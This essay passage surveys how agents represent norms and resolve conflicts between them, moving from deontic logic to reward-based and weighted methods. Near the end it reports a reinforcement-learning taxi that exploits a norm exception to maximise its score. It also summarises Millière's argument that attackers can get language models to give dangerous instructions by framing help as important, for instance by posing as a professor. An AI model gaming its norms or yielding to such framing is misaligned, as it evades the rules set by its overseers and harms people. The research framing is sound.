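The group's newer paper, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), models each person as a language model that completes patterns. The person in effect asks what someone like them does in a situation like this. An explicit norm, such as "It is forbidden to eat apples", affects behaviour only when the person recalls it. People follow implicit norms without being able to state them precisely. Repetition can turn an explicit norm into an implicit one by moving it from memory into the language model's weights.

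In this theory, a sanction is information rather than a number added to a reward. If you complain to a friend that the prime minister behaved badly, the prime minister loses nothing, but your friend learns what people expect of prime ministers. The theory therefore explains how people learn from sanctions aimed at others, which is hard to explain if a sanction is only a loss to its target.

Leibo and colleagues hold that individuals do represent norms, though a norm's force comes from many people representing it in a similar way. The term "implicit norm" could end up covering any trained habit. Leibo and colleagues' definitions partly guard against this. They define an agent as sensitive to a sanction if adding a memory of someone disapproving of an act makes the agent less likely to perform it. An experimenter could test this by adding such a memory to a language-model agent and checking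 whether its behavior changes.

### Where the definitions disagree

The three views give different verdicts on the same cases.

| Case | Cognitive view | Behavioural view | Appropriateness view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading speed race | No norm | No norm, as only one outcome is possible | No norm, as nobody disapproves of speed |
| Price-setting pairs | No norm, as neither program has a normative belief | A norm, if punishment maintains the prices | No norm, as the pattern holds only within the pair |
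| Naming game | A convention | A norm, below the threshold size | A convention, as nobody disapproves of a mismatch |
| Distance from strangers in conversation | Doubtful, as few people can state the rule | A norm, if reactions maintain it | An implicit norm |

Conversational distance is a problem for the cognitive view. The distance people prefer differs markedly between Hungary and neighbouring Ukraine and Slovakia, although the climates are similar. Castelfranchi requires an explicit mental representation of the norm, which most of these people probably lack. A defender could reply that someone who steps back from a stranger recognises a breach, but this recognition need not be explicit.

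The naming game is a problem for the behavioural view. The simulated drivers who learned to keep left or right would pass the same three tests, though none of them ever objected to another's driving. A collision damages a driver's stake as a reprimand would, so the definition does not distinguish a sanction from an ordinary harm. The third test may also exclude too much. It would count a rule that every community reaches as social scaffolding, however strictly people enforced it, and nearly every human society forbids killing one's neighbours.

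Even clearly passing all three tests would reveal little about what any agent knows, because a group of agents with written rules and a group with tables of expected profits could produce the same results. Agents from the two groups might still behave quite differently if they moved to another group. EMIL-A's recognisers kept their norms when they changed settings, whereas the pricing programs lost most of their coordination when they changed partners. Anagnou and Salge leave such differences to their second step, the search for mechanisms.

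An investigator who looked only for normative beliefs would make the opposite mistake. They would find 3,375 numbers and no rule inside a pricing program, and might conclude that there was nothing to study, even though customers were still paying too much. Competition law has a similar gap because it typically targets explicit agreements, and Calvano and colleagues' programs left no trace of one.

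Finding the pattern still isn't enough to choose a remedy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that only an agent that carries a rule can be deterred, and that changing the pairings would disrupt these programs instead. But the disruption might not last. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched programs that could still learn, the programs settled into new high prices in less than a tenth of the original training time.

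## How do explicit rules resolve conflicts between norms?

An agent that stores its norms as explicit rules can compare them before it acts and detect conflicts. For example, a newcomer that has stored the growers' two rules can determine that no action satisfies both when the field is dry and the tap is inside the fence. It still needs a procedure for deciding which rule takes priority.

### Kinds of conflict

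In the simplest kind of conflict, one norm requires an action and another forbids it, as when one grower's notice calls for watering at noon and another's prohibits it. Two obligations can also clash. Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, describes a shop worker who must answer the phone as soon as it rings and must also serve at the till between ten and eleven. These duties conflict only if the phone rings during that hour.

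A permission can also contradict a prohibition. If the growers allow visitors into any field at harvest time but never repeal the trespass rule, the newcomer doesn't know whether they will fine it for going in. It can still comply with both norms by staying out, since nobody has to use a permission. According to the survey by Santos, Zahn and colleagues, *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, some researchers therefore call this an inconsistency rather than a conflict.

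The watering rule and the trespass rule conflict at the dry field only because of where the tap is. Neither rule mentions the action the other governs, and the newcomer could obey both if a hose reached over the fence. Santos and colleagues call such conflicts indirect. A program can find them only if it has facts about its surroundings as well as the rules. *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman, 2008) gives an example in which agents may move around an area but must not fly, and flying turns out to be the only way to move.

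Some conflicts appear only when the agent makes a plan. Suppose the newcomer finds three dry fields an hour before sunset, with the taps on the path this time, and each field takes 25 minutes to water. It has time for any two, so no pair of duties conflicts, but it can't water all three. Every detection method that Santos and colleagues describe compares norms two at a time and would miss this conflict, but a planner would detect it. The planner in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) accepts a set of norms that may be impossible to satisfy together, generates possible sequences of actions, and works out which norms each sequence breaks.

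### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

Standard deontic logic, the system that most later ones modify, does not allow a reasoner to keep two conflicting rules and reason from both. In this logic, O p ("p is obligatory") is true if p holds in every ideal world, meaning one where everything goes as it should. Two principles follow. By inheritance, if p implies q, then O p implies O q, so a newcomer that must carry a full bucket must carry a bucket. By conjunction, if O p and O q are both true, then so is O (p ∧ q), where ∧ means "and".

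Let w stand for "the newcomer waters the field", e for "the newcomer enters the field" and b for "the newcomer burns down the orchard".

1. O w. This is the watering rule.
2. O ¬e. This is the trespass rule.
3. w → e. The tap is inside the fence.
4. O e, by inheritance from 1 and 3.
5. O (e ∧ ¬e), by conjunction from 4 and 2.
6. (e ∧ ¬e) → b. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement.
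7. O b, by inheritance from 5 and 6.

The newcomer must therefore burn down the orchard. By the same steps, it must also not burn it down, and must do anything else we put in place of b. (Strictly, inheritance works only through logical truths, so the logic has to treat the location of the tap as one.) Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, call this "normative explosion". In the picture of ideal worlds, it happens because there is no world where the newcomer both waters the field and stays out, so there are no ideal worlds, and every statement counts as true in all of them.

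Standard deontic logic also has an axiom that p and ¬p cannot both be obligatory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* calls "No Conflicts". With this axiom the contradiction arises sooner, because lines 2 and 4 already violate it. Like Anderson's axiom that a sanction is always avoidable, it rules out the conflict but doesn't help the newcomer choose.

### Blocking the derivation

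An obvious repair is to allow conjunction only when the agent can meet both obligations. That blocks line 5, since nobody can both enter and stay out. But there is a way round it:

1. O e, as before.
2. O (e ∨ b), by inheritance, since "enters" implies "enters or burns down the orchard".
3. O ((e ∨ b) ∧ ¬e), by conjunction with the trespass rule. The repair permits this step, because the newcomer could stay out of the field and burn down the orchard.
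4. O b, by inheritance, since an agent that does one of two things and not the first does the second.

Van der Torre and Tan's system blocks this derivation by fixing the order of the steps. The agent first conjoins whatever obligations it can, then derives weaker ones from the results, and may not conjoin again. Since "enters or burns down the orchard" is a weakened obligation, the newcomer can't conjoin it with anything, and the derivation stops at the second step.

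Giving up conjunction would also stop the explosion, but the agent would lose inferences it needs. Suppose the growers' rule were "water a dry field or tell its owner", and a drought order forbade watering. The agent should conclude that it must tell the owner, but it can do so only by combining the two norms. Van der Torre and Tan's ordering keeps this inference because it applies conjunction first. Kasenberg and Scheutz remark that every way of blocking the explosion weakens some principle that logicians had thought self-evident. Blocking it also leaves the original conflict unresolved. The agent no longer has to derive unrelated obligations, such as burning something, but it still has two conflicting ones.

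### Narrowing one of the norms

Vasconcelos and colleagues resolve a conflict by rewriting one of the norms so that the two no longer overlap. Their program reports a conflict between a prohibition and an obligation or permission if both norms can apply to the same agent, role and action, if some set of values (such as a location) satisfies the conditions of both, and if the periods in which they are in force overlap.

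In an example from Vasconcelos and colleagues, one norm obliges an agent to place a sensor on a map where x is between 10 and 50 and y is between 5 and 45. Another forbids placing it where x is between 5 and 60 and y is between 15 and 40. The norms conflict in the rectangle where x is between 10 and 50 and y is between 15 and 40. The program can cut this rectangle out of the prohibition, which Vasconcelos and colleagues call "curtailment". Two forbidden strips then remain, one on either side of the rectangle.

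At the dry field, the procedure would go like this:

1. The program consults a list of facts about what actions involve. Watering this field consists of entering it and opening the tap, so the duty to water becomes a duty to enter and a duty to open the tap.
2. It compares the duty to enter with the ban on entering. Both apply to the newcomer, in this field, this afternoon, so they conflict.
3. It looks for a policy that says which of the two to narrow.
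4. It cuts the overlap out of that norm. A narrowed trespass rule keeps everyone out of other people's fields, except that the newcomer may enter this one. A narrowed watering rule no longer covers fields that the newcomer would have to trespass on.

If no policy applies, the program narrows the new norm. Ren and colleagues' language-model agents similarly kept the norm they had adopted first.

An agent can follow the resulting rules without further reasoning, but maintaining them takes work. If the growers later repeal the watering rule, the exception to the trespass rule should go too. The program therefore stores its whole history, returns to the point before the repealed norm was added, and adds all the later norms again. The rewriting can also produce a very large number of norms. Each condition in an old norm can produce a separate narrowed version of the new one, and each version may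 then conflict with the next old norm. With five conditions per norm and ten old norms, the worst case is 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million versions. Vasconcelos and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice.

A more serious limit is that the program doesn't consider why a norm exists. In their main scenario, a commander has to evacuate stranded aid workers, but one norm forbids flying helicopters in bad weather. A nearby team has helicopters that could fly, but another norm forbids sharing intelligence with that team. The program finds two possible exceptions, one allowing a flight to the workers' area and one allowing the commander to share information about that area with a single contact. Either exception removes the contradiction. Flying would still be dangerous under the first, but the norm's record doesn't include the reason for the ban, so the program treats the two exceptions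 alike and leaves the choice to the commander.

### The higher, the later or the more specific norm

Most policies for choosing between conflicting norms come from law. *Lex superior* gives priority to the norm from the higher authority, *lex posterior* to the more recent norm, and *lex specialis* to the more specific one.

If the growers' assembly made the trespass rule and a foreman made the watering rule, the newcomer stays out under *lex superior*. If the assembly made both rules, *lex superior* doesn't resolve the conflict. Under *lex posterior*, the newcomer waters the field if the watering rule is newer.

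Specificity is harder to apply. Joyce borrows an example from the philosopher John Horty, in which one norm says not to eat with your fingers and another says to eat asparagus with your fingers. The asparagus norm covers only part of what the first one covers, so it counts as an exception. Neither of the growers' rules is an exception to the other, because the trespass rule also covers fields that aren't dry, and the watering rule also covers dry fields that the newcomer may freely enter. *Lex specialis* therefore can't resolve their conflict unless the growers reword the watering rule as "whoever finds a dry field that belongs to someone else must water it".

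The policies can also contradict one another, for example when the newer norm comes from the lower authority. Santos and colleagues describe a system by Şensoy and colleagues that avoids some of these clashes by applying *lex posterior* only to norms from the same authority. The system can also avoid choosing between the norms by searching for a plan that ends one of them. The newcomer might call the owner over to open the tap. Once the field is wet, the duty to water it ends, and the newcomer has never trespassed. I think this is the best answer available at the dry field, and it is what a considerate person would do, but searching for such plans can take impractically long in the worst case.

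### A calculus for instructions that change

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) expresses the preference for later norms as a logic. A conclusion is defeasible if the agent would withdraw it on learning something contrary. The calculus treats what a person says ("You must help me cook") as evidence of what that person believes, and recalculates the beliefs after each new statement. It leaves the statements unchanged, so it needs no record of rewritten norms.

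The calculus relies on the inheritance principle from standard deontic logic. Obligations extend to more general actions, so someone who must help cook vegetables must cook vegetables. Prohibitions extend to more specific actions, so someone who must not cook vegetables must not cook peppers. A later, contrary statement blocks the inference.

If your sister says "You cannot cook vegetables" and then "You must help cook vegetables", the calculus treats the second statement as an exception to the first, so you must help but still may not cook peppers on your own. If she says them in the opposite order, the prohibition cancels the obligation entirely.

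The dry field has the same structure, because the newcomer can't water it without entering it. If the growers announced the trespass rule first and the watering rule later, the newcomer must go in and water, though it is still not allowed to go in to pick apples. If they announced the trespass rule last, the newcomer must stay out. If a hose reaches over the fence, the newcomer can water without entering, so it must water the field from outside, whichever rule came first.

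Curtailment and the calculus can therefore give opposite answers from the same two rules:

| Method | Trespass rule is older | Watering rule is older |
|---|---|---|
| Curtailment without a policy | Stay out | Water the field |
| Curtailment with *lex posterior* | Water the field | Stay out |
| Defeasible calculus | Water the field | Stay out |

The default in the first row keeps established rules in force when a new rule conflicts with them, whereas the other two let the new rule prevail, on the assumption that it reflects a change of mind. Neither approach is based on facts about the orchard.

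Olson and colleagues call *lex specialis* a red herring. They argue that in many cases where a specific norm seems to override a general one, the two never conflicted. "You must cook" and "You cannot cook vegetables" are compatible, because you can cook something else. They are right about that example, but Horty's asparagus example is harder to explain this way. If an etiquette book gives the exception for asparagus on page 1 and the general rule against eating with fingers on page 2, the calculus lets the later rule cancel the earlier one, and we end up eating asparagus with a fork. Any human reader would keep the exception. Olson and colleagues designed the calculus for one person's changing instructions, not for a code of rules, and the order of statements is a better guide for that purpose. But it can still fail. If a grower repeats the old trespass rule merely as a reminder, the reminder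 becomes the latest statement and cancels the duty to water.

### Choosing a compatible set

With more than two norms, settling one conflict can affect others, so some methods choose among whole sets of norms. Joyce builds a graph in which each norm is a point and a line joins any two that conflict. A standard algorithm then colours the points so that no two joined points share a colour, which means that all the norms of one colour are compatible. The program scores each colour, and the agent adopts the norms of the colour with the best score.

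Suppose the newcomer must also be at the packing shed by sunset, and can't both get there and water the field. The watering rule now conflicts with the trespass rule and the shed rule, which don't conflict with each other. The watering rule gets one colour, and the other two share another. If the score is the number of norms, the newcomer follows the trespass and shed rules and doesn't water the field. If the score counts how often a norm outranks one it conflicts with, and the watering rule outranks both of the others, the newcomer waters the field.

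Joyce proves that the chosen set of norms is always "admissible", a term from argumentation theory. In that theory, claims are treated as arguments that can attack one another, and a set is admissible if its members don't attack each other and at least one member attacks each outside argument that attacks the set. The proof guarantees less than the term suggests, because Joyce treats every conflict as a mutual attack. Each norm therefore attacks whatever attacks it, so any set without conflicts is admissible.

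Scoring colours instead of norms can also make the newcomer drop its most important norm in favour of one that ranks below it. This happens, for example, when the trespass rule outranks the watering rule, and the watering rule outranks two minor duties that also conflict with it. The watering rule's colour scores 2, for the two duties it outranks. The other colour scores only 1, for the trespass rule's win over the watering rule, so the newcomer drops the trespass rule.

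A refined version keeps all the norms but narrows those with lower-scoring colours, so that they apply only where they don't conflict with the preferred norms. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of norms, much more slowly than the exponential worst case of Vasconcelos and colleagues' program. Joyce's experiments, which used random graphs of 16 norms, did not include this version. They mostly measured how many norms the simpler versions kept, or how often those norms outranked the ones dropped, rather than whether an agent following them would behave sensibly.

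### Ranking obligations against desires

The BOID architecture, which Jan Broersen and colleagues introduced in 2001, adds desires, which the newcomer has so far lacked. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and each of these components is a list of if–then rules. The agent starts from what it observes. It then repeatedly takes the highest-ranked rule whose condition holds, and accepts the conclusion unless it contradicts something already accepted. When no rule is left to apply, the accepted conclusions become the agent's candidate goals.

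The order of the components determines the agent's character. Beliefs usually come first to prevent wishful thinking. An agent that ranks obligations above desires is "social", and one that does the reverse is "selfish". If old intentions outrank both, the agent is slow to change its plans.

Suppose the dry field also has ripe apples, and the newcomer wants them. A social newcomer starts from its beliefs, including that watering the field means entering it. If its trespass rule ranks above its watering rule, it accepts "stay out" and then rejects both watering and apple-picking. A selfish newcomer considers its desire before its rules, so it accepts "go in and pick apples". It then skips the trespass rule, which contradicts that conclusion. The watering rule contradicts nothing it has accepted, so it also waters the field.

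The order of components settles conflicts between a duty and a wish, but the growers' two rules are both obligations. To choose between them, BOID also needs a ranking of the rules within the obligation component. Without that ranking, the procedure yields two acceptable sets of goals, one that includes watering and one that includes staying out.

### What to do after breaking a norm

Whatever the newcomer decides, it may then have further duties. If it leaves the field dry, it should at least tell the owner. A duty that applies only when the agent has violated another duty is called a contrary-to-duty obligation. Unlike Lopez y Lopez's enforcement norms, which govern how others respond to a violation, it binds the violator.

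These duties cause trouble in standard deontic logic even when the original norms are compatible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* illustrates this with a broken promise to help a friend. In the orchard, suppose the newcomer must water a certain field (w), with nothing in the way. If it waters, it must not bother the owner about it; if it doesn't, it must tell the owner (t). It forgets to water. In symbols:

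1. O w
2. O (w → ¬t)
3. ¬w → O t
4. ¬w

Lines 1 and 2 imply O ¬t, because in every ideal world the newcomer waters the field and so leaves the owner in peace. Lines 3 and 4 imply O t. The newcomer therefore both must and must not tell the owner, and the explosion can start again. Unlike at the dry field, where the growers' own rules clash, their instructions here are sensible, and the contradiction comes from how the logic represents them.

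A common remedy is to make the condition part of the obligation. O(t | ¬w) means that the newcomer must tell the owner if it has not watered, and O(¬t | w) means that it must not tell the owner if it has. If the newcomer has not watered by sunset, only the first obligation's condition is met. Van der Torre and Tan apply their two-phase method to such conditional obligations.

The method for resolving a conflict affects which of these duties the newcomer has. If its program narrows (curtails) the watering rule so that it never applied to the fenced field, the newcomer has broken no rule, owes no fine, and has no duty to tell anybody. If the watering rule remains in force but the trespass rule outweighs it, the newcomer has broken the watering rule for a good reason and must tell the owner. The second treatment seems better here, since the owner would want to know that the field is dry. Under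 curtailment, a designer would have to remember to add that duty as a separate norm.

### When nothing ranks the norms

All of these procedures need information beyond the two rules to determine which should take precedence. Curtailment needs a policy, the defeasible calculus needs the order of the statements, graph colouring needs a score, and BOID needs a ranking. Joyce prefers to derive rankings from properties of the norms, such as their date or source, instead of having a designer list them, but somebody still has to decide that those properties matter.

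Suppose the growers' assembly adopted both rules in a single vote, so they have equal authority and the same date. Neither is more specific. Without an applicable policy, Vasconcelos and colleagues' program narrows whichever rule it loads second, so what the newcomer does depends on the order of lines in a file. In Olson and colleagues' calculus, as its axioms are written, simultaneous statements defeat each other, so the newcomer concludes neither that it must water this field nor that it must not enter to water it. Joyce's algorithm breaks the tie arbitrarily.

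An arbitrary choice between two norms is defensible if they are equally important, since the newcomer does no worse by following either. It is harder to defend if the norms are incomparable, meaning that neither is more important but they aren't equal either. One way to tell the difference is to add a small reason to one side, such as a few more thirsty trees. This should settle a true tie, but it may not settle a conflict between incomparable norms.

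For both cases, Kasenberg and Scheutz propose giving each norm a number for how much it matters. The agent then takes the highest-priority norms and picks the compatible set with the largest total. If watering counts for 3 and staying out for 2, the newcomer waters the field. This produces an answer unless the totals are equal, but it treats incomparable norms as comparable, and the designer has to find the numbers.

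## Can rewards and sanctions resolve a conflict between norms?

The growers' fines already give each of their two rules a number, so the designer may not need to supply any. A newcomer that has paid both fines could compare them at the dry field and break the rule with the smaller fine.

### The smaller expected loss

Suppose the growers decide that watering matters more than staying out of one another's fields. They raise the fine for leaving a field dry from 1 point to 5 and keep the fine for trespass at 2. They catch 90% of trespassers, who are easy to spot from the path, but only 20% of those who leave a field dry, because hardly anyone notices who walked past without watering it.

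At the field with the tap inside the fence, the newcomer has to break one of the rules. Multiplying each fine by the chance of paying it gives:

- Go in and water: 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points
- Stay out and leave the field dry: 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 point

An agent that maximises its reward leaves the field dry, although the growers rank watering higher. To change its choice, the growers would have to catch more than 36% of those who neglect a field or raise the fine above 9 points.

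A planner that knows the fines and the chances of detection can calculate all this in advance. A Q-learner reaches roughly the same two values by paying fines, but it takes longer to learn about the rare one. After leaving five fields dry, it still has about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) of never having been fined for it, in which case its estimates will not include a penalty for neglecting a field.

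Both agents settle the conflict in the sense that they can choose what to do next, but neither has judged one rule more important than the other, and their choice depends on what the growers can see. The same is true of an agent facing opposed sanctions from two groups. If the growers fined trespass and a separate water board fined dry fields, the agent would obey the group whose fine multiplied by its detection rate was larger. It could therefore break the more important norm because the group enforcing that norm detected fewer violations.

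### What a fine reveals about priority

An agent that recognises fines as sanctions could record their size separately from their frequency. It would then find that the growers take 5 points for a dry field and only 2 for trespass, and might conclude, correctly in this example, that watering ranks higher than staying off others' land.

However, a group may also set a high fine because it seldom catches anyone. If the growers cared equally about both rules and wanted an average penalty of 1.8 points per violation, they would have to fine neglect 9 points and trespass 2. An agent that read priorities from the size of the fines would think watering far more important. An agent can therefore infer priorities from sanctions only if the size and frequency of the sanctions track those priorities, and an agent that sees only its losses can't check whether they do.

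The growers' reaction to someone who has faced the conflict is better evidence. Suppose they waive the trespass fine for anybody who went in to water. Entering the fenced field then carries no penalty, while leaving it dry still loses 1.0 point on average, so even a simple reward learner will learn to water the field if it tries going in. Sanctions do produce the right behaviour here, but the learner has learned only what to do at this kind of field and may need separate experience of every other conflict. Twenty norms can form 190 pairs, and conflicts can also involve three or more norms.

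The experiments by Köster, Vinitsky, Villatoro, Li and their colleagues don't test whether an agent can learn priorities from sanctions alone, because none of their learners has to break one enforced norm to keep another. NormGym and the test by Wynn and colleagues enforce only one norm at a time. *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) proposes a method that deals with conflicts, but between principles of moral philosophy that the designers build into the agent.

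### Weighing norms instead of fines

Kasenberg and Scheutz keep the arithmetic of the reward learner but attach the numbers to the norms themselves. Their agent incurs a cost for breaking a norm whether or not anybody notices. It stores each norm as a formula in linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens over time. In this logic, G means "at every step from now on" and U means "until". The growers' rules could read:

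G ¬inside

G (dry → (¬sunset U watered))

The first formula requires the newcomer to stay out of other people's fields at every step. The second requires that whenever the newcomer finds a dry field, it waters the field before sunset.

Earlier planners looked for the behaviour most likely to satisfy all the formulas together. In a conflict that probability is zero whatever the agent does, so every plan ties for best, including burning down the orchard. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid the tie by letting the agent suspend a norm temporarily, at a price:

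1. A program turns each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks whether the agent has kept the norm so far and which duties are still open.
2. The program joins these automata to a Markov decision process, so that each state describes both the surroundings and the standing of every norm.
3. At each step the agent chooses an action and also chooses, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. Suspending a norm makes its automaton skip that step and costs the agent the norm's weight, w.
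4. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected "violation cost", the sum of γᵗw over all the steps t at which the agent suspends a norm.

The discount factor γ makes later violations count for less, as it does for later rewards. The planner can also handle uncertainty, which most purely logical methods leave out, because it averages the cost over all possible outcomes.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. Its norms were to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not to talk to people while they are speaking (5), not to get damaged (200), and not to let people be injured (40,000). With γ = 0.99, the robot faced these conflicts:

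| Situation | Violation costs | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle would damage the robot but dries up in three steps | Wait: 2.97. Vacuum: 200 | Waits |
| Broken glass may injure the person and would damage the robot | Ignore it for one step: at least 5,001. Vacuum: 200 | Vacuums |
| The same, but the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone | Warn and leave the glass: 103.96. Vacuum: 200 | Interrupts the call |

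The figure of 5,001 is 0.125 × 40,000, for the one-in-eight chance that the person walks into the glass at the next step, plus 1 for the dirty room. In another test, the robot had only the duty to clean. It stopped now and then to recharge, because a short break from cleaning brings a smaller penalty than letting the battery go flat and leaving the room dirty forever.

The choices look sensible, but the last one in the table depends heavily on the discount factor γ. After the warning, the robot leaves the glass on the floor for good. Discounting limits the penalty for a permanently dirty room to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the likely interruption adds 3.96. With γ = 0.996, the total would be about 254, and the robot would vacuum up the glass despite the damage. Kasenberg and Scheutz say that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable.

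### Inferring the weights from behaviour

In this first version, the designer sets the weights. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) try to learn them from another agent's behaviour. They assume that this agent minimises its violation cost, and search for the weights that would make such an agent behave most like the one observed.

They tested this in a grid of nine cells. The demonstrator starts in the bottom-left corner. It should spend as much time as possible in a good cell at the top left and stay out of a bad cell that lies directly between the two. Moves go in the wrong direction one time in five, so even passing close to the bad cell is risky. The demonstrator's route depends on how many times heavier the norm against the bad cell is than the norm about the good one:

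| Ratio of the weights | What the demonstrator does |
|---|---|
| Below 1.82 | Goes straight through the bad cell |
| 1.82 to 9.5 | Goes round through the centre |
| 9.5 to 14 | Goes round by the far side |
| Above 14 | Gives up on the good cell |

The learner saw ten demonstrations of ten steps each. In the first three cases it found weights that reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly, though not the true weights. For example, when the two norms counted equally, it estimated 0.67 for the good cell and 0.33 for the bad one. It couldn't have done much better, since any ratio below 1.82 leads to the same route. In the fourth case the learner gave a little weight to a nonexistent ban on entering the good cell and chose some wrong moves. An agent under such a ban behaves much like one that has given up on reaching the cell.

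A newcomer could use this method at the orchard by watching what growers do at fenced dry fields. If they go in and water, watering must carry more weight for them. But the method recovers the priorities people act on, which may differ from those they profess and enforce. If the growers choose whichever option has the lower expected fine, they leave such fields dry, and the newcomer will conclude that the trespass rule ranks higher.

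Both versions have serious limits. The planner needs the probability of each result of each action, and the designer has to write the formulas, or at least a list of candidates. Computing time also grows exponentially with the number of norms. At each step, there are 16 ways to keep or suspend four norms and more than a million ways to keep or suspend twenty.

The violation cost also depends on how long a violation lasts. Suppose neglecting a field adds 3 to the violation cost once, while trespassing adds 2 per step. If the newcomer needs two steps inside the fence to water the field, going in adds almost 4, so it stays out, even though the watering norm has the larger weight. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that the badness of breaking a real moral norm probably doesn't depend mainly on duration, but they think their approach could work with other measures.

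### Many small violations against one grave one

Adding up penalties also allows many minor violations to outweigh a serious one, which some designers want and others try to prevent. Suppose the newcomer's penalty is 20 for letting a field burn and 2 for each trespass. If it can only bring water to a burning field by crossing eleven other growers' fields, the trespasses add up to 22, so it lets the field burn. It would bring the water if it had to cross only nine fields, and at ten the penalties would be equal.

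Under strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, the agent finds the options that best satisfy the most important norm and uses the next norm only to choose among them. A newcomer that ranks the norm about fire above the norm against trespass therefore crosses all eleven fields, and would still do so if there were a thousand.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* counts it as an advantage of weights that many light violations can together outweigh one grave violation. That is reasonable if the newcomer would trample eleven growers' seedlings to save a patch of grass, but harder to accept if somebody is asleep in the burning field, because the damage to the seedlings could then outweigh saving that person.

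Summed penalties can produce the same behaviour as a strict priority between norms if the penalty for breaking the more serious norm is large enough. If the newcomer never has to cross more than 30 fields, any penalty above 60 for letting a field burn will make it cross them. Designers usually find such numbers by trial and error, which becomes unwieldy when norms conflict. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) describes an algorithm that takes the designer's ranking of the norms and calculates punishments that make a reward learner follow it. The learner keeps a separate value estimate for each norm, so the designer can drop a norm without retraining by setting its weight to zero.

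The method punishes violations instead of rewarding compliance because an earlier design, which rewarded compliance, gave learners a reason to delay finishing their task. An agent counts as complying with a conditional norm even when the condition doesn't hold, as a newcomer does with the watering rule when every field is wet. Learners could therefore earn more points by delaying.

Strict priority causes trouble when an agent can't be certain of avoiding the most serious violation. Suppose that opening a tap starts an electric pump, which has one chance in 10,000 of causing a fire. If the penalty for a fire is 60 points, the expected penalty is 0.006 points, and the newcomer waters the field. If avoiding fire has strict priority over everything else, the newcomer never opens a tap again. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) point out in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours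 with Deep RL* that in risky surroundings such an agent may ignore its own task and all its lower-priority norms to reduce the risk slightly.

A "fuzzy" preference can replace strict priority, so that a large improvement on a lesser norm can outweigh a marginal loss on a more important one. The designer defines a measure of how good a policy is overall, and a search program tries different punishments until it finds some that lead to a good policy. Neufeld and colleagues used this method to train neural-network learners on Pac-Man, in a maze with two ghosts, and report better overall performance than with the strict ordering. Someone still has to decide how to trade one norm off against another, because the measure includes that trade-off.

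### A learner with a separate judge

Another approach is to have a reasoning program handle the norms while the learner finds out by trial and error how to satisfy that program. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), a "normative supervisor" judges the learner's actions and punishes violations. The "Pinocchio" pipeline, which Benoît Alcaraz developed for a doctoral thesis defended in March 2026, extends this idea to cases where several parties disagree. The learner corresponds to Pinocchio and the judge to Jiminy Cricket, the puppet's conscience.

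In the main example, the learner drives a taxi, and stopping on the road is forbidden. The judge holds one set of arguments from the taxi company and another from the police. The company argues that taxis are an exception, and the police reply that the exception does not apply if there is a parking space nearby. When the taxi stops, the judge checks which arguments apply and which of them defeat others. If two arguments defeat each other, a ranking of the parties decides between them. The judge then sends the learner a violation signal of −1 if the ban survives and 0 otherwise.

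The learner keeps two tables of values, one for reward and one for violations. In an illustration from the thesis, a customer is waiting at the roadside near a parking space, and the speed limit is 50 km/h:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi first keeps the actions with the fewest violations and then takes the one with the highest reward, so it drives on to the parking space for a reward of 50. If each violation had instead subtracted 30 points from the reward, the taxi would have stopped on the road, for a score of 70. Alcaraz advises against such penalties because a large enough reward can always outweigh them. A more tolerant version of the learner also considers actions whose expected violations are within a set margin of the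 minimum.

Alcaraz tested both versions in a simulated town of 100 squares, with two million learning steps. In the first test, the strict taxi broke no norms in its final run and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. In the second, it earned the full 140.5 points, again with no violations. In a town with a short cut over the pavement, only the tolerant taxi took it, earning more points but committing one violation.

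The perfect score in the second test involved exploiting one of the company's arguments, that a taxi may speed if it is running late in the evening. The test penalized waiting only once the taxi had a passenger, so the taxi learned to wait for evening and then speed. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance". Exceptions that settle conflicts can be abused in the same way. If the growers waive the trespass fine for anyone who comes to water, a newcomer that likes apples has a reason to wait until a field dries out before entering.

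These experiments show that a learner can reliably carry out another program's rulings, including their exceptions, but they don't show how the taxi would handle a conflict in which every option breaks a norm. In the version Alcaraz tested, all norms count equally. At the fenced dry field, such a learner would estimate one violation whether it went in or stayed out, so its choice would depend on its reward table, and it would go in if there were apples to pick. Alcaraz suggests ranking the norms or giving them weights.

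### Conflicting norms in language models

Developers of language models also use rewards to instil norms. In preference fine-tuning, people judge a model's replies, and further training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. Developers usually want the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. These norms can conflict, for example when a user who claims to be a professor asks for dangerous instructions to use in an ethics class.

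In *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment*, Millière (2025) argues that this training cannot teach a model to resolve such conflicts. It strengthens the habits of helping and refusing, each in situations like those in the training data. When a request triggers both, its wording determines which habit the model follows. An attacker therefore only has to make helping seem important enough to get the model to comply. People can consider how much each norm matters in a particular case, but Millière holds that language models cannot do this reliably.

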